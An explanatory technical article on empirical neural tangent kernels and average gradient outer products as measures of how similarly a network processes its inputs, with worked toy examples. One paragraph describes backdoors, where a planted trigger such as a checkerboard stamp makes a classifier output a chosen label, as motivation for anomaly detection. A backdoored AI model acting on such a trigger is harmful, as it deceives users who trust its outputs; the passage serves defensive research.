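# Neural tangent kernels and gradient outer products as measures of how similarly a network treats its inputs

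## What does it mean for a network to treat two inputs alike?

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) and the average gradient outer product (AGOP) are tools for measuring how similarly a trained neural network treats its inputs. Both use gradients, which describe how the network's output responds to small changes, in its weights for the eNTK and in its input for the AGOP. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use both tools because a network's answers to two inputs don't show whether it reached them in the same way.

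### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network computes an output $f_w(x)$ from an input $x$ and a list of adjustable numbers, the weights $w$. The input might be an image, represented as a list of pixel values, or a sentence, represented as a sequence of words. The output might be a score for each possible label or next word. A large language model has billions of weights. Most networks work in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and these intermediate numbers are the network's activations.

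Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the output lies from the desired one. For a single example with target $y$, a common choice is half the squared error, $\tfrac12 (f_w(x)-y)^2$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is the list of its derivatives, one per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone increases slightly. One step of gradient descent moves every weight a little way against the gradient:

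$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla_w L$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

A very small network makes this concrete. It takes two numbers, squares each, and adds the squares using two weights:

$$f_w(x) = w_1 x_1^2 + w_2 x_2^2$$

Let both weights equal 1, and consider the inputs A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−2, 0). Their outputs are 1, 1 and 4. Suppose the target for A is 2. The loss on A is then ½, and its gradient is (−1, 0) because the second weight is multiplied by zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step takes the weights from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1), which raises the output for A from 1 to 1.1. The step used only A, but it also raises the output for C from 4 to 4.4, because that output depends on the first weight too. The output for B started out equal to A's but stays at 1, because it depends only on the second weight.

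Inputs are compared using gradients of the network's output, which don't depend on a target. The parameter gradient lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. In the small network it is $(x_1^2, x_2^2)$, which gives (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (4, 0) for C. The input gradient lists the derivatives of the output with respect to the input. At the starting weights it is (2, 0) for A, (0, 2) for B and (−4, 0) for C. If a network has several outputs, each output has its own gradient, and stacking these gradients gives a matrix called the Jacobian.

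### Kernels and their eigenvectors

A kernel is a symmetric function of two inputs that scores their similarity and equals an inner product of feature vectors:

$$k(x, x') = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(x')$$

The feature map $\phi$ turns each input into a list of numbers, and the inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. The choice of feature map therefore determines which inputs count as similar. *Kernel methods in machine learning*, by Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola, presents kernels as similarity measures that let algorithms designed for ordinary vectors work on other kinds of data. For a dataset of $n$ inputs, the $n \times n$ table of pairwise kernel values is called the kernel matrix, or Gram matrix.

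With the three parameter gradients above as feature vectors, and with rows and columns in the order A, B, C, the kernel matrix is

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 4 & 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

The entry for A and C is 4, which matches the training step, where the output for C rose four times as far as the output for A. The entry for A and B is 0, and the output for B did not change.

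An eigenvector of $K$ is a list of numbers $v$ that multiplication by $K$ only rescales, so that $Kv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. It has one entry per row of $K$, so it assigns one number to each data point. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 17, is (1, 0, 4), or roughly (0.24, 0, 0.97) at unit length. It gives A and C numbers of the same sign and gives B zero, so it picks out the inputs whose outputs depend on the first weight. The eigenvector (0, 1, 0), with eigenvalue 1, picks out B. The remaining eigenvalue is zero because three feature vectors with two entries each cannot all be linearly independent.

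In a dataset of sentences, a researcher can compare such a list of numbers with a known property, such as whether each sentence contains a plural noun. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (Lin, 2025) therefore treats eigenvectors as candidates for the features a network has learned.

The example also has a defect. C dominates the leading eigenvector only because its feature vector is four times as long as A's. Cosine normalisation removes the effect of length by dividing each kernel value by the lengths of both vectors:

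$$\frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert\phi(x')\rVert}$$

The result always lies between −1 and 1. For A and C it is exactly 1, and the leading eigenvector of the normalised matrix is (0.71, 0, 0.71), which weights A and C equally. But the cosine discards the length of each parameter gradient, which reflects how strongly the output responds to the weights.

### Four ways to compare two inputs

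The simplest comparison uses the raw inputs. It measures how alike the data are before any network processes them, and it can mislead badly. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, point out that shifting a textured image very slightly can greatly change the pixel-by-pixel distance, though a person barely notices the shift. The raw comparison fails completely for A and C in the small network. They point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, but the network removes the difference in sign by squaring.

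Comparing outputs shows whether the network gives the same answer, which is often what a user cares about, but it is weak evidence of how the network reached that answer. Charpiat and colleagues set this comparison aside because "a same output might be obtained for different reasons". A classifier with ten labels has to assign many different images to each label, and it need not process them all in the same way. Inputs A and B are a minimal example. Nor does a difference in outputs show that the network treats two inputs differently, since A and C have different outputs but share everything else that matters.

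A third option is to compare activations, which shows whether the network represents two inputs alike at a chosen layer. The usual construction, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) sets out, records a layer's activations for $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and then forms $XX^\top$, a kernel matrix over those inputs. This gets closer to the network's processing, but someone has to choose the layer, and Charpiat and colleagues object that the choice is arbitrary, as is any scheme for weighting several layers together. A layer can also carry information that the rest of the network ignores. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits might retain stroke thickness in an early layer, and two sevens drawn with different thicknesses would then look different at that layer even if thickness never affected the answer.

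The remaining comparison uses gradients to measure how far the output for one input would move if someone adjusted the weights to change the output for the other. Charpiat and colleagues define similarity this way. If every weight change that moves one output also moves the other, the network cannot distinguish the two inputs. They arrived at the definition through a practical problem with noisy labels. When the same input occurs $n$ times in a training set with independent errors in its labels, the best prediction under squared error is the average label, whose typical error is smaller than that of a single label by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Exact repeats are rare in real data, so the benefit must come from inputs that the network treats as near-repeats, and counting those requires a measure of similarity based on the network itself.

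Parameter gradients can be used to make this comparison. An entry is zero when a small change to the corresponding weight would not affect the output, so two parameter gradients can have a large inner product only if some of the same weights affect both outputs. The input gradient similarly shows which changes to the input would affect the output. For A and C, only the first coordinate affects the output, and it does so in opposite directions.

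Gradients describe only small changes around the current weights and the current input, so they don't reflect a component that is inactive for a given input and would become active only after a large change. The small network's parameter gradients equal its activations (the squares) because its only weights are the ones that multiply those squares. Parameter gradients and activations differ in a network with more layers.

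Researchers use the term "functional similarity" differently. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) use it for agreement between the outputs of two different networks. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) use it for similarity in how a single network processes two inputs, which is how we use it below.

### Behaviour that depends on context

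The word "bank" means different things in "central bank" and "river bank". *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) explains that a language model starts from the same stored vector for "bank" in both phrases, but the surrounding words can produce different activations. Behaviour is context-sensitive when one part of the input changes how the network uses another part.

Instructions have this effect on a larger scale. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) give language models a short list of facts about a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Fact 1 might be that the arrow from the first point to the second is present, and fact 2 that the arrow from the second to the third is absent. Two prompts contain the same list, but one tells the model to read fact 1 and the other tells it to read fact 2. The correct answer is "true" for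 the first prompt and "false" for the second.

When both arrows are present, the correct answer is "true" under either instruction. The two prompts are also almost identical as text, so comparing the raw inputs or the outputs reveals no difference. But a model that follows its instructions gives the same answer for different reasons, so deleting the second arrow changes its answer under one prompt and not under the other.

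Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, reduce the idea to a context and two features, where the context determines which feature decides the response. Behaviour is context-sensitive when the effect of replacing an input $x$ by $x'$ depends on the context $c$. Suppose that a model of house prices adds a fixed sum for a garden and another sum that depends on the town. The town affects the price, but a garden adds the same amount in every town, so the model is not context-sensitive. More generally, if $f(c, x) = g(c) + h(x)$, then replacing $x$ by $x'$ changes the output by $h(x') - h(x)$ whatever the context. The small network above is not context-sensitive either, because the contribution of each coordinate does not depend on the other.

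Context also makes it harder to say what "the same mechanism" means. A model that answers correctly under both instructions might contain a separate routine for each fact, or a single routine that looks up whichever fact the instruction names. If it has a single routine, the two prompts share a mechanism because they run through the same weights, but they also differ because their answers depend on different facts. Both ways of judging sameness are reasonable, and a similarity measure can match only one of them.

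### Why the mechanism matters

A network can give a correct answer for an undesirable reason. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) illustrates this with backdoors, which are hidden rules that an attacker plants in a model during training. An image classifier might output "airplane" because the picture contains an airplane, or because someone has stamped a small checkerboard on it. Checking the answer against the true label shows whether it is right, but not which of these processes produced it. Keenan and colleagues therefore want to measure whether a new input engages the same internal mechanisms as inputs the user already trusts.

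The question also matters for the many interpretability studies that look for a circuit, a small part of the model's computation that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, object to the standard procedure, which scores the importance of each connection on every example, averages the scores over the dataset and returns one circuit. Averaging assumes that the model processes all the examples in the same way, and the procedure doesn't test this assumption. They propose first grouping the examples by how similarly the model processes them, which requires a way to measure that similarity. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines whether a model relies on the same circuits when a user describes a task in an instruction and when the user conveys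 it through examples.

Mohapatra and Bassett suggest that measuring how a model's parts function in different tasks could guide interventions that change one behaviour and preserve others. If a model handles two contexts through the same weights, a correction made in one is likely to carry over to the other, whether or not the developer wants it to. If the mechanisms are separate, the correction may not carry over, and passing a test in the first context is weak evidence about how the model will behave in the second.

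## How does the empirical neural tangent kernel compare two inputs?

The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) scores two inputs by the inner product of their parameter gradients, taken for an actual finite network at its current weights:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_w(x') = \sum_\mu \frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_\mu}\,\frac{\partial f_w(x')}{\partial w_\mu}$$

The sum runs over every weight. A weight's contribution is negative if changing the weight slightly would move the two outputs in opposite directions. The matrix for inputs A, B and C above is an eNTK.

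### From one training step to a kernel

The formula follows from working out what training on one input does to another. Suppose that a network takes a single step of gradient descent on one example $x'$. The loss depends on the weights only through the output $f_w(x')$, so by the chain rule its gradient is

$$\nabla_w L = \ell'(x')\,\nabla_w f_w(x')$$

where $\ell'(x')$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. For half the squared error, $\ell'(x')$ is simply $f_w(x') - y'$. The step therefore changes the weights by $\Delta w = -\eta\,\ell'(x')\,\nabla_w f_w(x')$. If the step is small, the output at another input $x$ changes by about $\nabla_w f_w(x)\cdot\Delta w$, and substituting for $\Delta w$ gives

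$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\, K(x,x')\,\ell'(x')$$

In the earlier example, the learning rate was 0.1, the loss derivative at A was −1 and the kernel value for C and A was 4. The equation therefore gives a rise of 0.4 at C, which matches the actual change. The equation is exact in this example because the network's output is linear in its weights. For most networks, it leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the learning rate. When a step uses many training examples, their contributions add.

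Charpiat and colleagues reach the same inner product without a loss. They ask for the most efficient weight change that raises the output at $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$, which is a move along the parameter gradient at $x$, and then calculate its effect elsewhere. The output at $x'$ rises by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{K(x,x')}{K(x,x)}$$

This ratio is not symmetric, because changing the network's output on an input with a short gradient takes a large weight change, which then has a large effect on its outputs for other inputs. The eNTK omits the denominator, and the cosine divides by the lengths of both gradients.

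By design, the empirical neural tangent kernel uses gradients of the network's output rather than of the loss. Influence functions, an older technique for estimating how a training example affects a prediction, use gradients of the loss. Once a network has fitted most of a noisy dataset, the remaining loss derivatives largely reflect errors in the labels, so a similarity measure that included them would depend on which examples were mislabelled.

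### A network with two neurons

The following network has two hidden neurons and four weights:

$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{relu}(u_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{relu}(u_2 x)$$

The function relu returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. Let the input weights be $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = -1$, and let both output weights be 1. Then $f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which is the absolute value of $x$. The first neuron handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. The derivatives with respect to each weight are:

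| Input | Output | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $v_1$ | $v_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Inputs 1 and −1 have the same output, but no weight has a nonzero derivative for both, so $K(1,-1) = 0$. The same weights affect the outputs for inputs 1 and 2, so $K(1,2) = 1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2 = 4$, even though those outputs differ. The kernel depends on which weights affect each output and how strongly, regardless of the output values.

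A training step shows the same pattern. One step on input 1, with target 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, raises $u_1$ and $v_1$ to 1.1. The output becomes 1.21 at input 1 and 2.42 at input 2, but stays at 1 at input −1. The kernel equation predicts 1.2 and 2.4 for the first two. The actual values are slightly higher because the output depends on the product $u_1 v_1$, which is nonlinear in the weights.

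The kernel also depends on how a function is parameterized. The network $g(x) = w\lvert x\rvert$ with $w = 1$ gives the same output as the network above for every input. Its only parameter gradient is $\lvert x\rvert$, so its kernel value for 1 and −1 is 1, and their cosine is also 1. Both networks' values are correct, and they differ because the network above has separate parts for the two signs, while $g$ has a single part that ignores the sign.

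The kernel also depends on the scale of the weights, which is less desirable. Doubling $u_1$ and halving $v_1$ leaves the function and each neuron's contribution to it unchanged, but raises $K(1,2)$ from 4 to 8.5. Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients, which measure the size of a weight change by its effect on the function, would remove this kind of dependence.

The cosine also depends on whether the network has biases, which are weights that neurons add to their input sums whatever the data. Charpiat and colleagues prove that, for networks with biases, a linear last layer and no weight sharing, a cosine of exactly 1 implies equal outputs. The two-neuron network has no biases, so its inputs 1 and 2 can have a cosine of 1 despite their different outputs. Giving each hidden neuron and the output a bias of zero changes none of the outputs, but it lowers this cosine to about 0.95.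 It also raises the cosine for 1 and −1 from 0 to 0.25, because both inputs now use the output bias. A modest positive cosine can therefore come from a weight that every input uses.

### The infinite-width theory

The kernel's name and its mathematical theory come from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, who wanted to explain how gradient descent trains very wide networks. The width of a layer is its number of neurons. Widening the two-neuron network to $n$ hidden neurons, and dividing the output by $\sqrt{n}$ to keep its size under control, gives

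$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\,\mathrm{relu}(u_i x)$$

Its kernel is an average over neurons:

$$K(x,x') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\mathrm{relu}(u_i x)\,\mathrm{relu}(u_i x') + v_i^2\,\mathrm{relu}'(u_i x)\,\mathrm{relu}'(u_i x')\,x x'\Big]$$

Before training, the weights are independent random numbers, so by the law of large numbers the average approaches a fixed value as $n$ grows. If the weights come from a standard normal distribution, $K(1,2)$ approaches 2 and $K(1,1)$ approaches 1. Jacot and colleagues prove the corresponding result for fully connected networks of any depth. The limiting kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights.

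Jacot and colleagues also prove that the kernel stays at this limit throughout training. In a wide network, each weight only has to move by order $1/\sqrt n$. With the factor in front of the sum, this changes each neuron's contribution to the output by order $1/n$, and $n$ such changes together are enough to fit the data, but each term in the kernel's average barely changes. The proof assumes an activation function smoother than relu, though they doubt this is strictly necessary and use relu in their experiments.

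In one experiment, networks of depth 4 were trained to approximate the product of two input coordinates, with ten random initialisations at each of two widths. After 200 steps, the kernel had grown visibly at width 500 but stayed almost fixed at width 10,000. *Notes on Neural Tangent Kernels* gives a smaller demonstration with a single hidden layer of quadratic neurons. The kernel changes considerably during training with one, two or ten neurons, but is nearly constant with 1,000.

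A constant kernel makes the whole course of training solvable. Let $X$ be the training inputs, $y$ their targets, $K(X,X)$ the kernel matrix over the training set and $K(x,X)$ the row of kernel values between a new input and each training input. Under half the squared error, each step on the full training set multiplies the vector of training errors by $I - \eta K(X,X)$. Adding up the effects of all the steps at $x$ gives a geometric series, and its sum is

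$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big)$$

where $f_0$ is the network before training. If $f_0$ is zero, the formula reduces to $K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\,y$, which is kernel regression: each prediction is a weighted combination of the training targets, and the kernel determines the weights. The formula requires an invertible kernel matrix and a learning rate small enough for the series to converge.

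The small network from the first section has an exactly constant kernel, so we can check the formula on it. If training on A alone continues until A's output reaches its target of 2, the formula predicts that C's output will be 4 + 4 × (2 − 1) = 8 and B's will stay at 1. Training raises the first weight from 1 to 2 and leaves the second unchanged, which gives the same outputs.

At every training step, the part of the error that lies along an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so the network fits patterns with large eigenvalues first. For 512 images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues found a leading eigenvalue of 0.0457, whose eigenvector had nearly the same value for every image. The second eigenvalue was 0.00108, so error along its eigenvector shrinks about 42 times more slowly. They then trained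 networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on a target that differed from the initial output only along the second eigenvector. The wider the network, the closer its output stayed to the straight path that the theory predicts.

Researchers call this kind of training lazy because the weights move so little that the tangent kernel stays nearly constant. Large width can cause it, but *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) attributes it mainly to an implicit choice of scale. When a model's output is multiplied by a large constant, a tiny weight change is enough to fit the targets and barely alters the gradients. Nearly any model with adjustable parameters can train lazily this way, provided its output starts close to zero.

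A wide network need not be lazy if its output is made smaller. *Notes on Neural Tangent Kernels* also trains a network whose output is divided by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. The initial kernel is then very small and learning is slow, and the kernel changes sharply at about the time the errors fall.

### What changes at trained weights

In a lazy network, the architecture and random initial weights fix the kernel before training, so the network learns no new way of comparing inputs. A constant kernel is convenient for proofs, but the kernel can show something about learned mechanisms only if it changes during training. The theorem about a constant kernel then no longer applies.

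If the two-neuron network trains on input 1 until the output reaches 2, both $u_1$ and $v_1$ rise to $\sqrt2$, and $K(1,1)$ doubles from 2 to 4. $K(1,2)$ also doubles, so the regression formula still gives the right final output at input 2, though it underestimates the speed of training. Jacot and colleagues saw a similar effect and compared it to a higher learning rate, which may explain why their narrower networks converged faster. But when training changes different kernel values by different factors, the formula can also give the wrong final function.

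The one-step equation still holds, whatever the network's width, because it describes only the next small step from the current weights. At trained weights, it gives the effect of one more small step of plain gradient descent. It does not explain how the network reached its current outputs, because those came from many steps, each with its own kernel.

*Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 explanatory post, suggests using a tangent kernel to test whether a trained network treats a lion in the snow as more like a husky in the snow or a lion in the grass. But the post derives its kernel from the initial weights, which contain no information about lions or snow. Any learned preference for the animal or the background could appear only in the kernel at the trained weights.

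Commenters on that post disagreed about how much the difference matters. One argued that feature learning makes trained networks more powerful than their constant-kernel counterparts, and cited hidden neurons that come to detect curves or dogs' noses. Another replied that a theory could predict a network's outputs on new data without describing any of its internal features. That reply is somewhat persuasive if the aim is to predict generalisation, but such a theory wouldn't help interpretability researchers, who are looking for the internal features.

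Lin acknowledges that no proof justifies applying the kernel to trained networks in this way. The networks in that study were not lazy, and Lin calls the idea that the leading eigenvectors of their eNTKs track learned features a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture". Other researchers have examined whether kernel regression with the eNTK reproduces the trained network's outputs. Lin's conjecture does not require this, because an eigenvector could track a feature even if the regression predicted the outputs poorly.

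An eigenvector assigns numbers only to the inputs in the dataset, so Lin extends it to new inputs with a sum over the dataset:

$$F_\psi(x) = \sum_i \psi(x_i)\,K(x_i,x)$$

Here $\psi(x_i)$ is the eigenvector's entry for input $x_i$. In the first section's small network, the leading eigenvector was (1, 0, 4). The new input (3, 0) has kernel values 9, 0 and 36 with A, B and C, so its score is 153. The input (0, 5) scores zero because it does not use the first weight.

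Some of the kernel's structure does not depend on training. In the two-neuron network, no neuron can be active for both a positive and a negative input, whatever its weights, so $K(1,-1)$ is zero before training and stays zero. Lin makes the general point that the kernel already reflects the architecture and the dataset at initialisation. A researcher who finds a pattern in the kernel of a trained network therefore has to check whether the pattern was present before training.

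### One weight matrix at a time

The parameter gradient of a deep network may have billions of entries, but it has a simple structure within each layer. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ receives activations $a(x)$ and produces $z = Wa(x)$. Let $\delta_j(x) = \partial f/\partial z_j$ be the rate at which the final output $f$ changes with the $j$-th entry of $z$. Training software computes these derivatives backwards from the output, so $\delta(x)$ is called the backpropagated signal.

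The weight $W_{ji}$ multiplies activation $a_i$ and adds the result to $z_j$. Its derivative is therefore $\delta_j(x)\,a_i(x)$. Multiplying the derivatives for two inputs and summing over all entries of the matrix gives

$$K_W(x,x') = \sum_{i,j}\delta_j(x)\,a_i(x)\,\delta_j(x')\,a_i(x') = \big(a(x)\cdot a(x')\big)\,\big(\delta(x)\cdot\delta(x')\big)$$

The first factor is the overlap of the incoming activations, and the second is the overlap of the backpropagated signals, which describe how changes in the layer's output would affect the network's output. Two inputs score highly at this layer only if both their activations and their backpropagated signals are similar. Biases have a constant incoming activation of 1, so they contribute only the second factor. The full kernel is the sum of these contributions over every weight matrix and bias.

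The two-neuron network has two such matrices. For inputs 1 and 2, the input weights and the output weights each contribute 2 × 1, for the total of 4 found above. For inputs 1 and −1, both contributions are zero. At the input weights, the activations have a product of −1, but the signals have a product of zero because each input's signal travels back through a different neuron. The signals are identical at the output weights, but the activations there don't overlap.

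This factorisation shows how the eNTK relates to comparing activations. Charpiat and colleagues rewrite the kernel as a weighted comparison of all the activations in the network. The weight on each activation depends on how strongly both outputs respond to the neurons that receive it, so an activation with no effect on the rest of the network gets no weight. This removes the stroke-thickness problem and the need to choose a layer, although the kernel still depends on the scale of the network's parameters.

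Lin works out the factors for a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. At the last weight matrix, which converts activations into scores for each possible answer, the signal for a given answer is the same for every input. The kernel there is just the inner product of the final activations, so it adds nothing to an ordinary comparison of activations. Earlier in the network, at the matrix that feeds a layer of hidden neurons, the second factor depends on the inputs. If the neurons are relus, each one contributes to that factor only when both inputs activate it.

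If either factor is zero, the layer contributes nothing. Lin gives the example of networks that add two whole numbers, each encoded in the input by setting one entry to 1 and the rest to 0. The pairs (3, 5) and (3, 9) overlap at the first layer because they have the same first number. The pairs (3, 5) and (4, 4) have the same sum but differ in both numbers, so the first layer contributes zero for them before, during and after training. Only the later weights can contribute to a similarity based on the sum.

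### Sequences

A language model applies the same weight matrix at every position in a text, so the derivative for each weight adds up its effects at all positions. If $a_s(x)$ and $\delta_s(x)$ are the activation and the signal at position $s$, the kernel for that matrix becomes

$$K_W(x,x') = \sum_{s}\sum_{t}\big(a_s(x)\cdot a_t(x')\big)\,\big(\delta_s(x)\cdot\delta_t(x')\big)$$

The sums run over all pairs of positions, one from each text, so two texts of 64 words have 4,096 pairs. A word near the start of one text can therefore contribute to the similarity if the same word appears near the end of the other, provided the signals at those positions also match.

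Suppose one sequence gives a layer the activations $p$ and then $q$, and another gives it $q$ and then $p$, where $p$ and $q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and every signal is 1. Comparing the sequences position by position gives zero, but the kernel sums over all pairs of positions and equals 2. The kernel of each sequence with itself is also 2, so the cosine is 1 and this layer does not distinguish the two orders. If the output instead depends only on the first position of each sequence, the signals at the second position are zero, and so is the kernel. The order of the words affects this layer's kernel only through the activations and the signals.

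Charpiat and colleagues describe the same consequence for image networks that apply one filter at every location. In such a network, high similarity implies only that the first-layer activations match when averaged over the image, weighted by their effects on the output, not that they match location by location. They consider this appropriate because a similarity measure for a network that treats all locations alike should do the same. Because of this averaging, contributions from different pairs of positions can cancel, so two texts may share a mechanism even if their kernel value is near zero.

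### Networks with several outputs

A classifier has one output for each label, and a language model has one for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. The kernel therefore has a value for each pair of outputs:

$$K_{ij}(x,x') = \nabla_w f_i(x)\cdot\nabla_w f_j(x')$$

This value measures how much output $i$ at $x$ changes when a weight change pushes output $j$ at $x'$. For $N$ inputs and $C$ outputs, the full kernel has size $N \times N \times C \times C$, which soon becomes too large to store as $N$ or $C$ grows. In *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026) identify evaluating large Jacobians as the main computational obstacle.

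Finding eigenvectors requires an ordinary matrix, and Lin converts the array into one in two ways. The per-class eNTK keeps a single output $c$ and gives the $N \times N$ matrix of values $K_{cc}(x,x')$, whose eigenvectors assign one number to each input. Mahowald and colleagues report that these matrices have low effective rank, meaning that a few eigenvectors account for most of their content. The flattened eNTK gives each input-output pair its own row and column, producing an $NC \times NC$ matrix. It keeps the interactions between outputs, but its eigenvectors assign a number to each pair instead of each input.

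The difference appears if the two-neuron network gets a second output, $\mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x)$, which equals $x$. The two outputs share the input weights and have separate output weights. For inputs 1 and −1, both per-class matrices have 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Only the flattened form also retains the values between the outputs, $K_{12}(1,1) = 1$ and $K_{12}(-1,-1) = -1$. These values mean that a small gradient step that raises the first output at input 1 also raises the second output there, while a step that raises the first output at input −1 lowers the second output there.

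In the infinite-width theory, the choice between the forms does not matter. Jacot and colleagues show that the kernel values between different outputs tend to zero and that all the per-class kernels become equal, so the network behaves like a set of separate networks with one output each. Finite networks do not have this property, so the choice can affect the result.

To get one number per input from a flattened eigenvector, Lin arranges its entries in a table with a row for each input and a column for each output. Lin then takes the scores from the table's leading singular vector, which captures the strongest single pattern across the rows. This discards the other patterns, but in the language model Lin studied, most of each eigenvector lay along the leading one.

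Some applications need only a single similarity score for each pair of inputs. The simplest way to get one is to sum the per-class values, $\sum_c K_{cc}(x,x')$, as *Notes on Neural Tangent Kernels* does. Charpiat and colleagues first normalise the whole $C \times C$ block and then average its diagonal:

$$\frac1C\,\mathrm{Tr}\Big[K(x,x)^{-1/2}\,K(x,x')\,K(x',x')^{-1/2}\Big]$$

The result lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 when an input is compared with itself. For classifiers, they apply this comparison to the scores the network computes before converting them to probabilities. When there are too many labels for this to be practical, they combine the outputs into a single output that separates the correct label from all the others.

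The layerwise eNTK sums over the weights of a single layer, in either the per-class or the flattened form. This shows where in the network a similarity arises and prevents one layer from dominating the others. Lin trained a transformer without the usual rescaling of activations between layers, and its eigenvalues differed by orders of magnitude from layer to layer. The eigenvectors of the full kernel mostly reflected the layer with the largest gradients, so Lin analysed each layer separately.

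## How does the average gradient outer product compare inputs?

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) uses input gradients where the empirical neural tangent kernel uses parameter gradients. Let $g(x) = \nabla_x f(x)$ be the input gradient of a function $f$ with $d$ input coordinates. Over a dataset $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the AGOP is the $d \times d$ matrix

$$G = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g(x_i)\,g(x_i)^\top$$

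Each term is an outer product, so its entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to coordinate $j$ times the derivative with respect to coordinate $k$. If $f$ has several outputs, we add their matrices.

The AGOP describes which directions in the input space affect the network's output. It has a row for every input coordinate, whereas the eNTK matrix has a row for every input in the dataset. The AGOP is therefore not a kernel over inputs, and its entries don't measure how similar two inputs are, so using it to compare inputs takes a further step.

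### Which directions matter

The linear function $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has the gradient (3, 1) at every input, so its AGOP is the same for any dataset:

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 3 \\ 3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For a direction $z$ of length 1, $z^\top G z$ is the average of $(g(x_i)\cdot z)^2$, the squared rate at which the output changes as the input moves along $z$. The largest eigenvalue is 10, and its eigenvector points along (3, 1), the direction in which the output changes fastest. The other eigenvalue is zero, with eigenvector (1, −3). Moving the input by (1, −3) raises the first term by 3 and lowers the second by 3, so the output doesn't change.

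The gradient of a nonlinear function varies from input to input. The first section's network of squares, with both weights equal to 1, has input gradients (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−4, 0) at A, B and C. Averaging their outer products gives

$$G = \frac13\begin{pmatrix} 20 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first coordinate gets five times the weight of the second, although the function depends on both coordinates in the same way. The imbalance comes from the dataset, where two of the three inputs lie on the first axis and one of those two is farther from the origin than B.

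The diagonal of the AGOP holds the average squared derivative for each coordinate, so for an image classifier it shows which pixels most affect the output. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. The network was right on 90.79% of test images, but the AGOP's diagonal was large around the eyes. Giving every face the same person's lips lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to a little above chance.

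The AGOP can overstate an input's importance when the function's slopes are steep only over very short distances. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, consider the function $\tfrac1n\cos(n^2x_1) + x_2$, which is $x_2$ plus a small, fast ripple. With $n = 10$, the ripple adds or subtracts at most 0.1, but its average squared slope is about 50, compared with 1 for $x_2$. The AGOP would therefore rank $x_1$ far above $x_2$, even though ignoring $x_1$ would barely reduce accuracy.

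### Two ways to compare inputs

One way to compare inputs with the AGOP is to reweight the distance between them:

$$\lVert x-x'\rVert_G^2 = (x-x')^\top G\,(x-x')$$

Any kernel that depends on distance can use this version. For the linear function above, the reweighted distance is the difference between the two outputs, so (0, 0) and (1, −3) are at distance zero. For other functions, the square of the reweighted distance estimates how much the output would change, on average over the dataset, if every input moved by $x - x'$.

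The other way is to take the inner product of the input gradients at two inputs, $g(x)\cdot g(x')$. This input-gradient kernel does compare inputs pairwise, and it is closely related to the AGOP. Stack the $n$ gradients as the rows of a matrix $J$. The AGOP is $J^\top J/n$, and the kernel matrix is $JJ^\top$. The matrices $J^\top J$ and $JJ^\top$ always have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which are 20 and 4 in the example:

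$$JJ^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 & -8 \\ 0 & 4 & 0 \\ -8 & 0 & 16 \end{pmatrix}$$

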